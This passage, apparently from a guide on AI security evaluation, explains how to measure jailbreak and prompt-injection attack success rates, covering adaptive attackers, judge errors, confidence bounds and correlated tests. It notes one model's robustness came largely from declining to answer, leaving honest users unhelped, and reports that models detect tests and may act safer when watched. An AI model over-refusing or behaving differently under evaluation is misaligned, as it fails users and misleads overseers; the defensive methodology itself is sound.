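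The persuasion row shows that a low-effort attack without feedback can find a serious weakness if it is the right kind of attack for the model. The persuasion method writes a new attack for each request but never reacts to the model's answers. It achieved almost nothing against Fable 5 but did nearly as well as full tree search against Fable 5.1. This complicates the usual advice to focus on adaptive attacks.

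The last row covers the *matched subset*, the two methods that Franco ran in full against all three models, with 15,652 attempts on each. Fable 5 was the most robust, followed by Opus 4.8 and then the newest model, Fable 5.1. Fable 5 stays first however many judges must agree, but Opus 4.8 drops to last if one or two votes are enough.

Franco also found that Fable 5 gave a non-empty response to only 56.1% of the matched attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that drew a response, tree search succeeded at similar rates of 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5's advantage against search therefore came mostly from declining to answer, which still protects against harm but may also leave honest users without help. Its advantage against persuasion remained. Among the attempts that drew a response, persuasion succeeded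 0.7% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

The comparison with Fable 5.1 is weaker because Franco tested that model some months later and used a newer language model to write the attacks, which may have made them stronger. The newer attacker can't explain every change in the results, because on child-safety requests the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. Franco considers the direction of the overall difference reliable but not its exact size.

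The models also failed on different subjects. On the matched subset, attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. A company choosing between them would need the attack success rates for the misuse it worries about most.

### Rates by setting and by safeguard

Opus 4.6's results also differed greatly between settings. In the system card, Anthropic gives these figures for Shade's attacks on the model with extended thinking on:

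| Setting | One attempt | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

Opus 4.6's 0% as a coding agent may have reflected a weak attacker as much as a strong model. Gray Swan had supplied a stronger version of Shade for the graphical tests than the one used in coding, after the old version stopped finding successful graphical attacks. By the time of Opus 4.8, the standard version could not find successful coding attacks on Anthropic's latest models either, so Gray Swan trained a stronger one against older models, including Opus 4.6. This new attacker achieved 57.5% of its coding goals against Opus 4.8 within 200 attempts with thinking on, and 95.0% with thinking off. Anthropic did not publish a result for Opus 4.6 against it.

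Human attackers didn't find coding easy either. Across all the models in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 2.5% of attempts succeeded in coding, 3.1% in graphical computer use and 4.8% in other tool use. The order differed for individual models. For example, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded most often in computer use, at 1.1%.

The benefit of safeguards varies widely by setting, so a developer can't assume that an improvement measured in one will apply in another. With thinking on, safeguards cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% in the browser and from 7.0% to 2.1% in coding. In graphical computer use, the rate fell only from 7.1% to 5.1%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 7 to 8 of 14, because one attempt in 200 succeeded in a scenario where none had succeeded without safeguards.

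The impressive browser figure also comes from attacks that red-teamers had developed against an older model. Nasr and colleagues broke filters that were different products, but they used a search that had access to each filter's alarms and confidence scores as it ran. A safeguard should be tested this way if real attackers can tell when it has blocked them.

### The case for static suites

Static suites are still useful. They cost little because the evaluator doesn't need prize money or a second model to write attacks. Adaptive tests can become too expensive to finish, as when Franco abandoned the iterative attack on Fable 5.1.

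Static suites also hold the attacker constant, so if the same stored attacks succeed more often after a software update, the cause is either the update or chance. This makes static suites good at catching *regressions*, cases where a change breaks something that used to work. A model that resisted 99.8% of old attacks last month and resists 95% today has a problem, even if the attacks are years out of date. With an adaptive attacker, the rise could also come from a change in the attacker. For this reason, Anthropic warns readers not to compare Opus 4.8's coding results with those in earlier system cards, and the new attack-writing model in Franco's study creates the same problem.

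Stored attacks are also realistic for some threat models, because many attackers copy what has worked for others. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters they could break are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. Adaptive tests can overstate how often real attackers would succeed, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the deployment and risks detection with every attempt. Anthropic calls the threat model behind its own adaptive tests "deliberately permissive", because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try many times.

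For the email agent, the company could rerun its 500 stored attacks after each change and add an adaptive test on a smaller sample of goals. The adaptive attacker should have the same access as an outsider in the threat model, who can send emails and read any replies but can't see the agent's instructions. A second adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defences fully, would show how much the company is relying on keeping them secret.

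The suite will need new attacks as the old ones stop working, and the obvious source is attacks that succeeded in adaptive tests or human red teaming. Dziemian and colleagues plan to refresh their suite through quarterly contests. Results after each refresh can't be compared directly with earlier ones, so the evaluator should run the old and new suites on the same version of the system at least once. Developers may also train a model on a suite they know, which is a separate reason to keep some attacks private.

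## Who decides that an attack succeeded?

The attack success rate can change with the judge even when the attacks and the system stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model judging the same jailbreak gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

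### Judges that read the response

Whether a jailbreak succeeded depends on what the model wrote, so the judge has to interpret text. The cheapest method is *text matching*, which looks for fixed phrases. A typical rule counts any response without a stock refusal as a success, so it wrongly flags evasive answers and gibberish. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares judges on 100 responses, about half of them real jailbreaks. A phrase-matching rule flagged 23% of the harmless ones as jailbreaks.

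A *trained classifier* is a model that has learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless responses. It can fail on text unlike those examples, and many attacks produce such text. In the same comparison, a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, missed 74% of the jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four newer safety judges against 6,642 human labels of responses that five attacks drew from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. However, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This excludes most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result measures performance on hard cases rather than over a whole test.

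A general-purpose *language model* with written instructions handles unusual wording better, but the style of a response can affect its verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. The response may also contain a prompt injection aimed at the judge.

Some evaluators have a *panel* of models vote. Franco, for example, required four of five judges to agree. Voting cancels out errors that the judges make independently, but not errors they share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on several of the harmful behaviours.

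Human judges are slow and expensive, and they still need a written criterion. The labellers in that study marked a response as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A company that counts only working instructions would get a lower success rate from the same responses.

### Judges that check what happened

A hijacked agent usually leaves evidence, such as a sent email or a changed file. A *state check* is code that looks for this evidence, so the tone of the agent's reply doesn't affect the result. It gives wrong results when its rule doesn't match the attacker's goal.

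A rule can be too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that when an attacker wants all unread emails forwarded, AgentDojo's check counts the attack as failed if a single email is missing or the agent misspells the address. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore also gives a relaxed rate that includes harmful actions with wrong or incomplete details. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four of five prompt injection benchmarks rely mainly on such yes-or-no rules, which miss many successes.

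A rule can also be too loose. The benchmark ASB counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls a harmful tool. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 5–28% of those successes include a refusal by the agent. These cases should still count if the call itself does the damage, as a payment would.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) sets out conditions that prevent some of these errors. The test must stop if there is nowhere to insert the planted text, because otherwise an attack that never took place would count as a failed one. The success rule must also specify a detail such as the recipient, so that ordinary use of the same tool doesn't count as a successful attack. *CoworkerBench* (2026) adds that a check must fail runs known to be wrong, and the saved state must contain enough evidence to determine the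 result.

Some evidence exists on how often state checks are wrong, but it comes from tests of ability rather than security. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In OSWorld, which checks the final state of a computer, the code had rejected valid solutions in 8 of 57 runs. They found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks business records. A wrongly recorded failure makes an agent look less capable than it is in an ability test, but safer than it is in an attack test.

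An evaluation can also combine state checks with a language model. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that corrupt the user's own task, for instance by inflating a refund from $899.99 to $1,074.99. Code checks amounts and recipients. Where the harm lies in the wording of a message, code extracts the text and a language model answers one yes-or-no question about it. People agreed with 97.2% of the automatic scores in a sample. The remaining 2.8% is small next to the average attack success rate of 17.0% without a defence. But it is larger than the 1.0–1.7% measured with CaMeL, the strongest defence in the study, so scoring errors could account for much of that rate.

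The email agent's judge searches outgoing mail for the forwarded message, so it would miss an agent that summarised the confidential message for the attacker instead.

### How errors change the measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it marks as successes. (For a detector, the false positive rate concerns harmless inputs instead.)

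If the true attack success rate is r, a share r of attempts succeed and the judge marks TPR of them. The other 1 − r fail, and the judge wrongly marks FPR of those. The expected measured rate is the sum:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\times r + \text{FPR}\times(1-r)$$

Take a true rate of 0.5% and a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. These are the expected results for 20,000 attempts:

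| | Marked as success | Marked as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real success** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Real failure** | 199 | 19,701 | 19,900 |
| **Total** | 289 | 19,711 | 20,000 |

The judge classifies about 99% of the attempts correctly, but the measured attack success rate is 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.5%. More than two-thirds of the reported successes are false. These errors also make improvements harder to detect. If a new defence halved the true rate to 0.25%, the measured rate would fall only to 1.2%.

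*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's missed successes and false successes balance when the true attack success rate is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). For this judge, that rate is about 9%. The judge overstates any lower rate and understates any higher one, because above 9% it misses more successes than it falsely reports.

Repeated attempts make at least one false positive more likely. If all of an attacker's 100 attempts at a goal fail, a judge with a 1% false positive rate still has a 63% chance of marking at least one as a success, assuming independent errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that Best-of-N, an attack that samples many responses and keeps the one a judge scores as most harmful, appeared to be the strongest attack tested on one small model. After the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share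 of flagged responses that were harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest rate.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for r gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to adjust the results of imperfect medical tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

In the example, (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives back 0.5%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires a judge that is better than guessing, meaning that its TPR is higher than its FPR. When the two rates are close, dividing by the small difference between them magnifies every error. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate.

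At low rates, the correction is fragile even with a good judge, because it subtracts two similar numbers. If the FPR in the example were really 0.5%, the corrected rate would be 1.1%. If it were 1.5%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. An evaluator therefore has to know the FPR very precisely, and can only estimate it from responses that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, where m is the measured rate, n the number of attempts, and n_F and n_S the numbers of labelled failures and successes:

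$$\frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n}+(1-r)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_F}+r^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_S}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

With 20,000 attempts, 1,000 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes, the corrected rate is 0.5%, plus or minus about 0.7 points. Uncertainty about the false positive rate accounts for 93% of the variance, so running more attacks would barely narrow the margin. Even with unlimited attacks, narrowing it to 0.2 points would take about 12,000 labelled failures. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a labelling budget implies labelling about 22 failures for every success.

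A measured rate of zero is even harder to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no problems. Without human labels, that result can't put an upper limit on the true rate, because a judge that misses every problem would also report zero.

### Comparing systems with the same judge

Using one judge for every system does not make a comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

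| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| **System B** | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Correcting each system's result with the judge's error rates on that system gives 50% for both. But if the evaluator measured the judge's errors only on system A and used them for both systems, system B's corrected rate would be 73%, and the false gap between the systems would grow from 14 points to 23.

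This happens with real judges too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on exam questions. When one judge graded biology answers, the gap between its TPR and FPR was 0.38 for one model but only 0.09 for the other. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better.

Such differences can arise in security tests for many reasons. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. The type of attack also matters, because attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request may make the model produce confused output, which some judges mistake for compliance.

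### An experiment that changed only the judge

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how the judge affects the success rates reported by Garak, a widely used open-source program that runs stored attacks on a model. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They then judged the same responses with both Garak's default judges, most of which are text-matching rules, and a language model, Grok 4.1.

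The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in a category called "Continuation" to 97% in one called "Misleading".

In the proposed remedy, the evaluator first runs two judges on the same responses to find the categories where they disagree. A separate language model then judges the responses in those categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. The evaluator uses this model's verdicts to pick the better judge for each category. Measured against this verifier (GPT-5.2), Garak's default judges were 72% accurate and Grok 4.1 was 89% accurate, although the defaults did better in four of the 22 categories. A majority vote of three language models was 88% accurate, slightly below Grok alone.

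Replacing only the worst default judges gave most of the benefit. The first few replacements raised accuracy to 81.9% for an extra $0.15 per scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements, then fell to 89.3% when Grok replaced every default judge, which cost an extra $5.25.

Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way with the choice of judge. They calculate this margin from the share of responses on which Grok and the verifier disagreed. It is a worst case, because disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out in the overall rate.

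The experiment shows convincingly that the judge matters, but the accuracy figures depend on the verifier. To check the verifier, one of the researchers labelled 200 responses and agreed with 93% of its verdicts. It had wrongly marked 10 failed attacks as successes, so its false positive rate in that sample was at least 5%. That error rate may be low enough for choosing between judges with 72% and 89% accuracy, but not for measuring an attack success rate of 1%.

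### Test prompts whose answers harm nobody

A judge can apply its instructions perfectly and still produce a misleading rate if the test prompts are invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts about political activity. A recurring fault was that prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, without asking it to do it. One asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 offered to help, asked for details and assumed the user meant a marketing campaign. Llama 3 refused the only request whose answer would clearly have broken the policy.

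A judge that counts every helpful answer as a success would report a high attack success rate on these prompts. Correcting for the judge's errors would not help, because it made none by its own criterion, so the evaluator has to check the prompts before running them. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review 111 draft test cases, checking among other things whether obeying the planted text would cause the stated harm. After revising or discarding the faulty cases, they kept 90.

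### How to validate a judge

To validate the judge, people label a sample of responses from the system under test, covering both successful and failed attacks. They use the written success criterion and don't see the judge's verdicts. Comparing their labels with the verdicts gives the judge's TPR and FPR. Overall agreement is not enough, since a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 99.5% of the time when 0.5% of attacks succeed.

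The sample must include responses that the judge marked as failures. Labelling only those marked as successes, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, shows how many reported successes are false but not how many real ones the judge missed. When successes are rare, a random sample may contain almost none, so the evaluator may need to add known successes from earlier tests or human red teaming.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method. This quickly becomes expensive because each combination needs its own labels, and four systems and five attack types make 20 combinations. An evaluator with a small budget can start with the combinations where two judges disagree most. The judge's error rates also need rechecking when a new model version changes how the system responds.

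At very low rates, having people review every reported success often takes less work than estimating the FPR precisely. In the worked example, reviewers would read 289 responses instead of labelling thousands of failures. Their review removes the false successes and leaves a rate of 0.45%, which is slightly too low because the judge missed 10 successes.

The email agent's company has only five reported successes and should read them all, because a judge with a 1% false positive rate would flag about five of 500 attacks even if none had worked. To look for missed successes, it could also read the outgoing mail from a sample of the other 495 tests and run the judge on staged leaks in which the agent forwards, summarises or quotes the confidential message.

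## How many tests does a claim need?

Suppose the company confirms that all five reported successes against the email agent are real. The measured attack success rate is 5 in 500, or 1%, but another 500 attacks of the same kind might well have produced 3 successes or 8. This *sampling error* remains even with a perfect judge, and only more tests or better-designed ones can reduce it.

### The margin of error around a rate

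For a rate m measured in n independent tests, the *standard error* estimates how far the result typically falls from the true rate:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

The standard error for 5 successes in 500 tests is 0.44 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of evaluations. The simplest method, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. It works badly for rates near zero, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that it has zero width when there are no successes. After 500 failed attacks, the interval would imply that the true success rate is exactly zero.

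Two other methods avoid this problem by finding the true rates that are compatible with the result. The *Wilson interval* includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities. It excludes a high rate if the chance of getting the observed number of successes or fewer would be below 2.5%, and a low rate if the chance of getting that number or more would be below 2.5%.

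| Method | 5 successes in 500 | 0 successes in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.13% to 1.87% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.43% to 2.32% | 0% to 0.76% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.33% to 2.32% | 0% to 0.74% |

A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, so it tends to be slightly wide. A 95% Wilson interval contains it close to 95% of the time on average, but sometimes less often.

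A security claim usually concerns only the upper end of the confidence interval, so evaluators can put the whole 5% risk of error there. This gives the *upper confidence bound*, the highest true rate still compatible with the results. If 5 of 500 attacks succeed, the bound is 2.1% by the Clopper–Pearson method. The company can then claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.1% of such attacks succeed, but not that fewer than 1% do.

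### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the company fixes the weaknesses behind the five successes and runs 500 fresh attacks, none of which succeeds. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tests would be (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

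The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For the email agent, 0 successful attacks in 500 tests still allows a true rate as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, 10 hostile messages a day would lead to about one successful attack every 17 days, if real attacks are like the tested ones.

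Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, rearranges the formula to find how many clean tests are needed to rule out a given attack success rate. The last column below gives the chance that a system with that rate would show no successful attacks in 520 tests, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests.

| True rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Chance of passing 520 tests anyway |
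|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |

A test of ordinary size can therefore rule out a 1% rate, but says little about a rate of 1 in 10,000.

These numbers assume that every attack fails. To rule out a 1% success rate, the company would need 473 tests if it allowed for one success and 1,049 if it allowed for five. It also has to choose the number of tests in advance. If it planned 299 tests, saw one success and then extended the run to 473, a system with a true rate of 1% would have a 7.6% chance of passing overall, rather than 5%.

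### Showing that one version beats another

Showing that a new version is safer than the old one usually takes more tests than putting an upper bound on one system's rate, because both measured rates have sampling error and the difference between them is often smaller than either rate.

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To detect a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂ with 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of announcing an improvement that isn't there, each version needs about this many tests:

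$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall in attack success rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per version, the figure that Kaur reports. The number rises to 4,670 if the test must also detect an increase. With 520 prompts per version, the test has only 22.6% power, so evaluators would miss a halving of the rate more than three times out of four.

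Kaur finds that none of eight well-known test suites reaches 80% power for this comparison. The largest, with 2,100 items, reaches 59.3%. The calculation uses only the number of items in each suite, so the figures reflect the suites' size and not their quality. Two of the suites, a multiple-choice quiz and a check for unnecessary refusals, don't measure harmful behaviour at all.

With so little power, finding "no significant difference" is weak evidence that an update is harmless. A team that wants to claim two versions are equally secure should first decide how large a change it would tolerate. It can then make the claim if the confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such equivalence tests. It also checks the testing process itself by comparing two samples from the same model,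 where any difference found is a false alarm.

False alarms also become more likely when a team makes many comparisons. If it tests 20 independent attack categories at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent change. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across all comparisons, including any that the team might otherwise leave out of its report.

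### Running both versions on the same attacks

A comparison needs fewer tests if both versions face the same attacks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each test item instead of comparing the two overall rates. The variance of the difference between versions A and B is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

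The last term is the saving, which is large when the same attacks tend to succeed against both versions and zero when success against one is unrelated to success against the other.

In this invented example, each of 2,000 attacks is run once on each version:

| | New version: success | New version: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version: success** | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| **Old version: failure** | 1 | 1,979 | 1,980 |
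| **Total** | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |

The attack success rate fell from 1% for the old version to 0.5% for the new one. Both versions faced the same attacks, so only the 12 attacks that gave different results help show which is safer. Of these, 11 succeeded only against the old version and one only against the new. If the versions were equally secure, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.6% of the time. If each version had instead been tested on a separate set of attacks, a drop or rise in the rate at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

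Separate 95% Wilson intervals for the attack success rates of the old and new versions overlap (0.65% to 1.54% and 0.27% to 0.92%), so a reader who takes overlap to mean "no difference" would miss the improvement. If about 80% of the attacks that beat the new version also beat the old one, detecting this improvement with 80% power takes roughly 1,700 attacks run on both versions, compared with 3,679 per version if each is tested on different attacks.

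The saving is smaller if success is mostly luck. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will rarely succeed against both versions in a single run each, even if neither version has changed. Running each attack several times helps by averaging out some of the randomness in the model's behaviour. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance of the average score. Further repeats can't bring the total reduction above two-thirds in that example, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the suite.

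Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the system under test and can even increase the variation between questions.

### Near-duplicate attacks

All the sample sizes so far assume that the tests are independent. But test suites often contain many rewordings of the same attack, and these tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of attacks overstates the amount of evidence.

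The usual correction uses the average number of attacks in a family, m, and the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ. The correlation is 0 if attacks in the same family are no more alike in outcome than any others, and 1 if they always share the same outcome. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the email agent's 500 attacks came from 50 templates, with ten versions of each, and none succeeded. The table gives the upper confidence bound by two methods. The first divides 3 by the effective sample size. The second uses a *beta-binomial* model, in which the success rate varies between templates.

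| Correlation ρ | Effective sample | Bound from 3/n_eff | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 263 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 6.0% | 5.8% |

Kaur describes the effective-sample formula as a first approximation and recommends a model such as the beta-binomial for the reported bound. In this example the formula gives a bound that is too pessimistic, but both methods show that duplicates can make the bound from a clean result several times weaker.

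Measured correlations between related questions can be very high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 question variants for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule averages 0.896. Its thousands of questions therefore provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error at a score of 75% grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. On popular reading and mathematics tests, Miller found that standard errors were up to three times as large after allowing for related questions. Attack suites may be more or less varied than these tests, which is a reason to measure ρ for each one.

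With no successes, however, the results contain no information about ρ. The evaluator has to estimate it from another system on which some of the attacks work, or judge similarity from the attacks themselves. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does the latter. It breaks each jailbreak into its component techniques, ignores those that every jailbreak shares, and measures how much any two jailbreaks have in common. A pool of jailbreaks with identical components has an effective size of 1, regardless of how many jailbreaks it contains.

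Repeated attempts create the same problem. In the browser test of Claude Opus 5 described earlier, all ten attempts failed in each of 129 environments with the strongest safeguards on. Treating these as 1,290 independent tests gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. Counting each environment once gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar environments where at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The second bound is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that attempts in the same environment are independent.

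Kaur gives an example where the published numbers don't allow such a choice. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

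### Adaptive campaigns

An adaptive attacker's attempts are even less independent, because each one depends on what happened before. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages and revises each one based on the last reply. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no memory of the first campaign.

Suppose an automated attacker makes 200 attempts at each of 20 goals against the email agent and never succeeds. Treating all 4,000 attempts as independent would give an upper bound of 3/4,000, or 0.075%, on the success rate per attempt. Counting the 200 attempts at each goal as one campaign gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of goals that such an attacker would achieve within 200 attempts. If the attacker uses what it learns on one goal to attack the next, the campaigns aren't independent either, and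 20 overstates the number of independent tests.

The 14% looks poor beside the bound from a static suite, but it refers to a much stronger attacker.

### What a null result is worth

A *null result* is a test in which no attack succeeds. Kaur argues that its value depends on how much more likely it is with an acceptable system than with an unsafe one. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent trials without a success, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

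$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of 9. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 stored prompts would be needed for the same effect when the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns cut the odds by less than 8. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a procedure informative, because it may succeed against everything. (The percentages are illustrations, not measurements of real campaigns.)

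Distinguishing an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one can take more clean tests than the rule of three requires. A run of 299 clean tests rules out a 1% rate with 95% confidence, but an agent with an acceptable rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of producing that run. The run therefore lowers the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of only 4.5. Lowering them by a factor of 10 takes 458 clean tests. The right factor to require depends on the losses from accepting an unsafe agent and from rejecting an acceptable one.

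Confirming that a harm is very rare takes an impractical number of tests. If the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, and the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent tests with no harmful result would not halve the odds that the system has the unsafe rate rather than the acceptable one. Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for harms this rare.

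#### A system known to be vulnerable

Evaluators can measure q₁ by running the same procedure on a *positive control*, a reference system known to have the weakness. For the email agent, this could be an older version known to forward confidential messages when tricked.

*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a system of 245 AI agents that search websites for security flaws. On one deliberately vulnerable practice site, it produced 27 verified findings. On a related site, known to contain a common database flaw, it reported none. The system's strict rules of evidence kept unconfirmed findings out of the report but also caused it to miss a real weakness. If the site had been unfamiliar, readers could easily have taken the empty report to mean that it was secure.

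One positive control is not enough to estimate q₁, the probability that a campaign breaks a vulnerable system, precisely, and even ten leave a wide range. If the campaign breaks 9 of 10 vulnerable systems, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for q₁ runs from 56% to almost 100%. Even if the campaign never succeeds against an acceptable system, a failed campaign divides the odds that the system is vulnerable by only 2.3 if q₁ is 56%, compared with 10 if q₁ is 90%.

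#### Where the argument is weaker

The formula assumes that repeated campaigns are independent, which is doubtful when they use the same program or people with similar skills. Suppose a program always breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, and never breaks the rest because it lacks the necessary technique. The first failed campaign cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of 9, and further campaigns add nothing, but the formula would give a factor of 59,049 after five. Testing with a different kind of attacker is probably more informative than running the same one again.

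The reference system must also behave like the system under test. Kaur acknowledges that a model may act more safely when it detects a test, which would make q₁ measured on the reference too high. Current models can detect tests without difficulty. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work. It identified at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. This result does not show whether the model behaves better when it detects a test.

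The chance of success against an acceptable system, q₀, is even harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

Kaur finds that, when the unsafe rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence that a system is acceptable than a run with one success. Both results point towards an acceptable system, though, because an unsafe one would average 5.2 successes over 520 prompts and an acceptable one 2.6. The successful attack still reveals a weakness that someone could exploit, so it shouldn't be ignored.

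### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

The limits above come from recording each test only as a success or a failure. A failed attack may have come close to working, and several research groups have tried to use this information to estimate rates too low to observe directly.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, even if it is tiny. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

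$$\log(\text{share of queries scoring above }\psi) \approx a\psi+b$$

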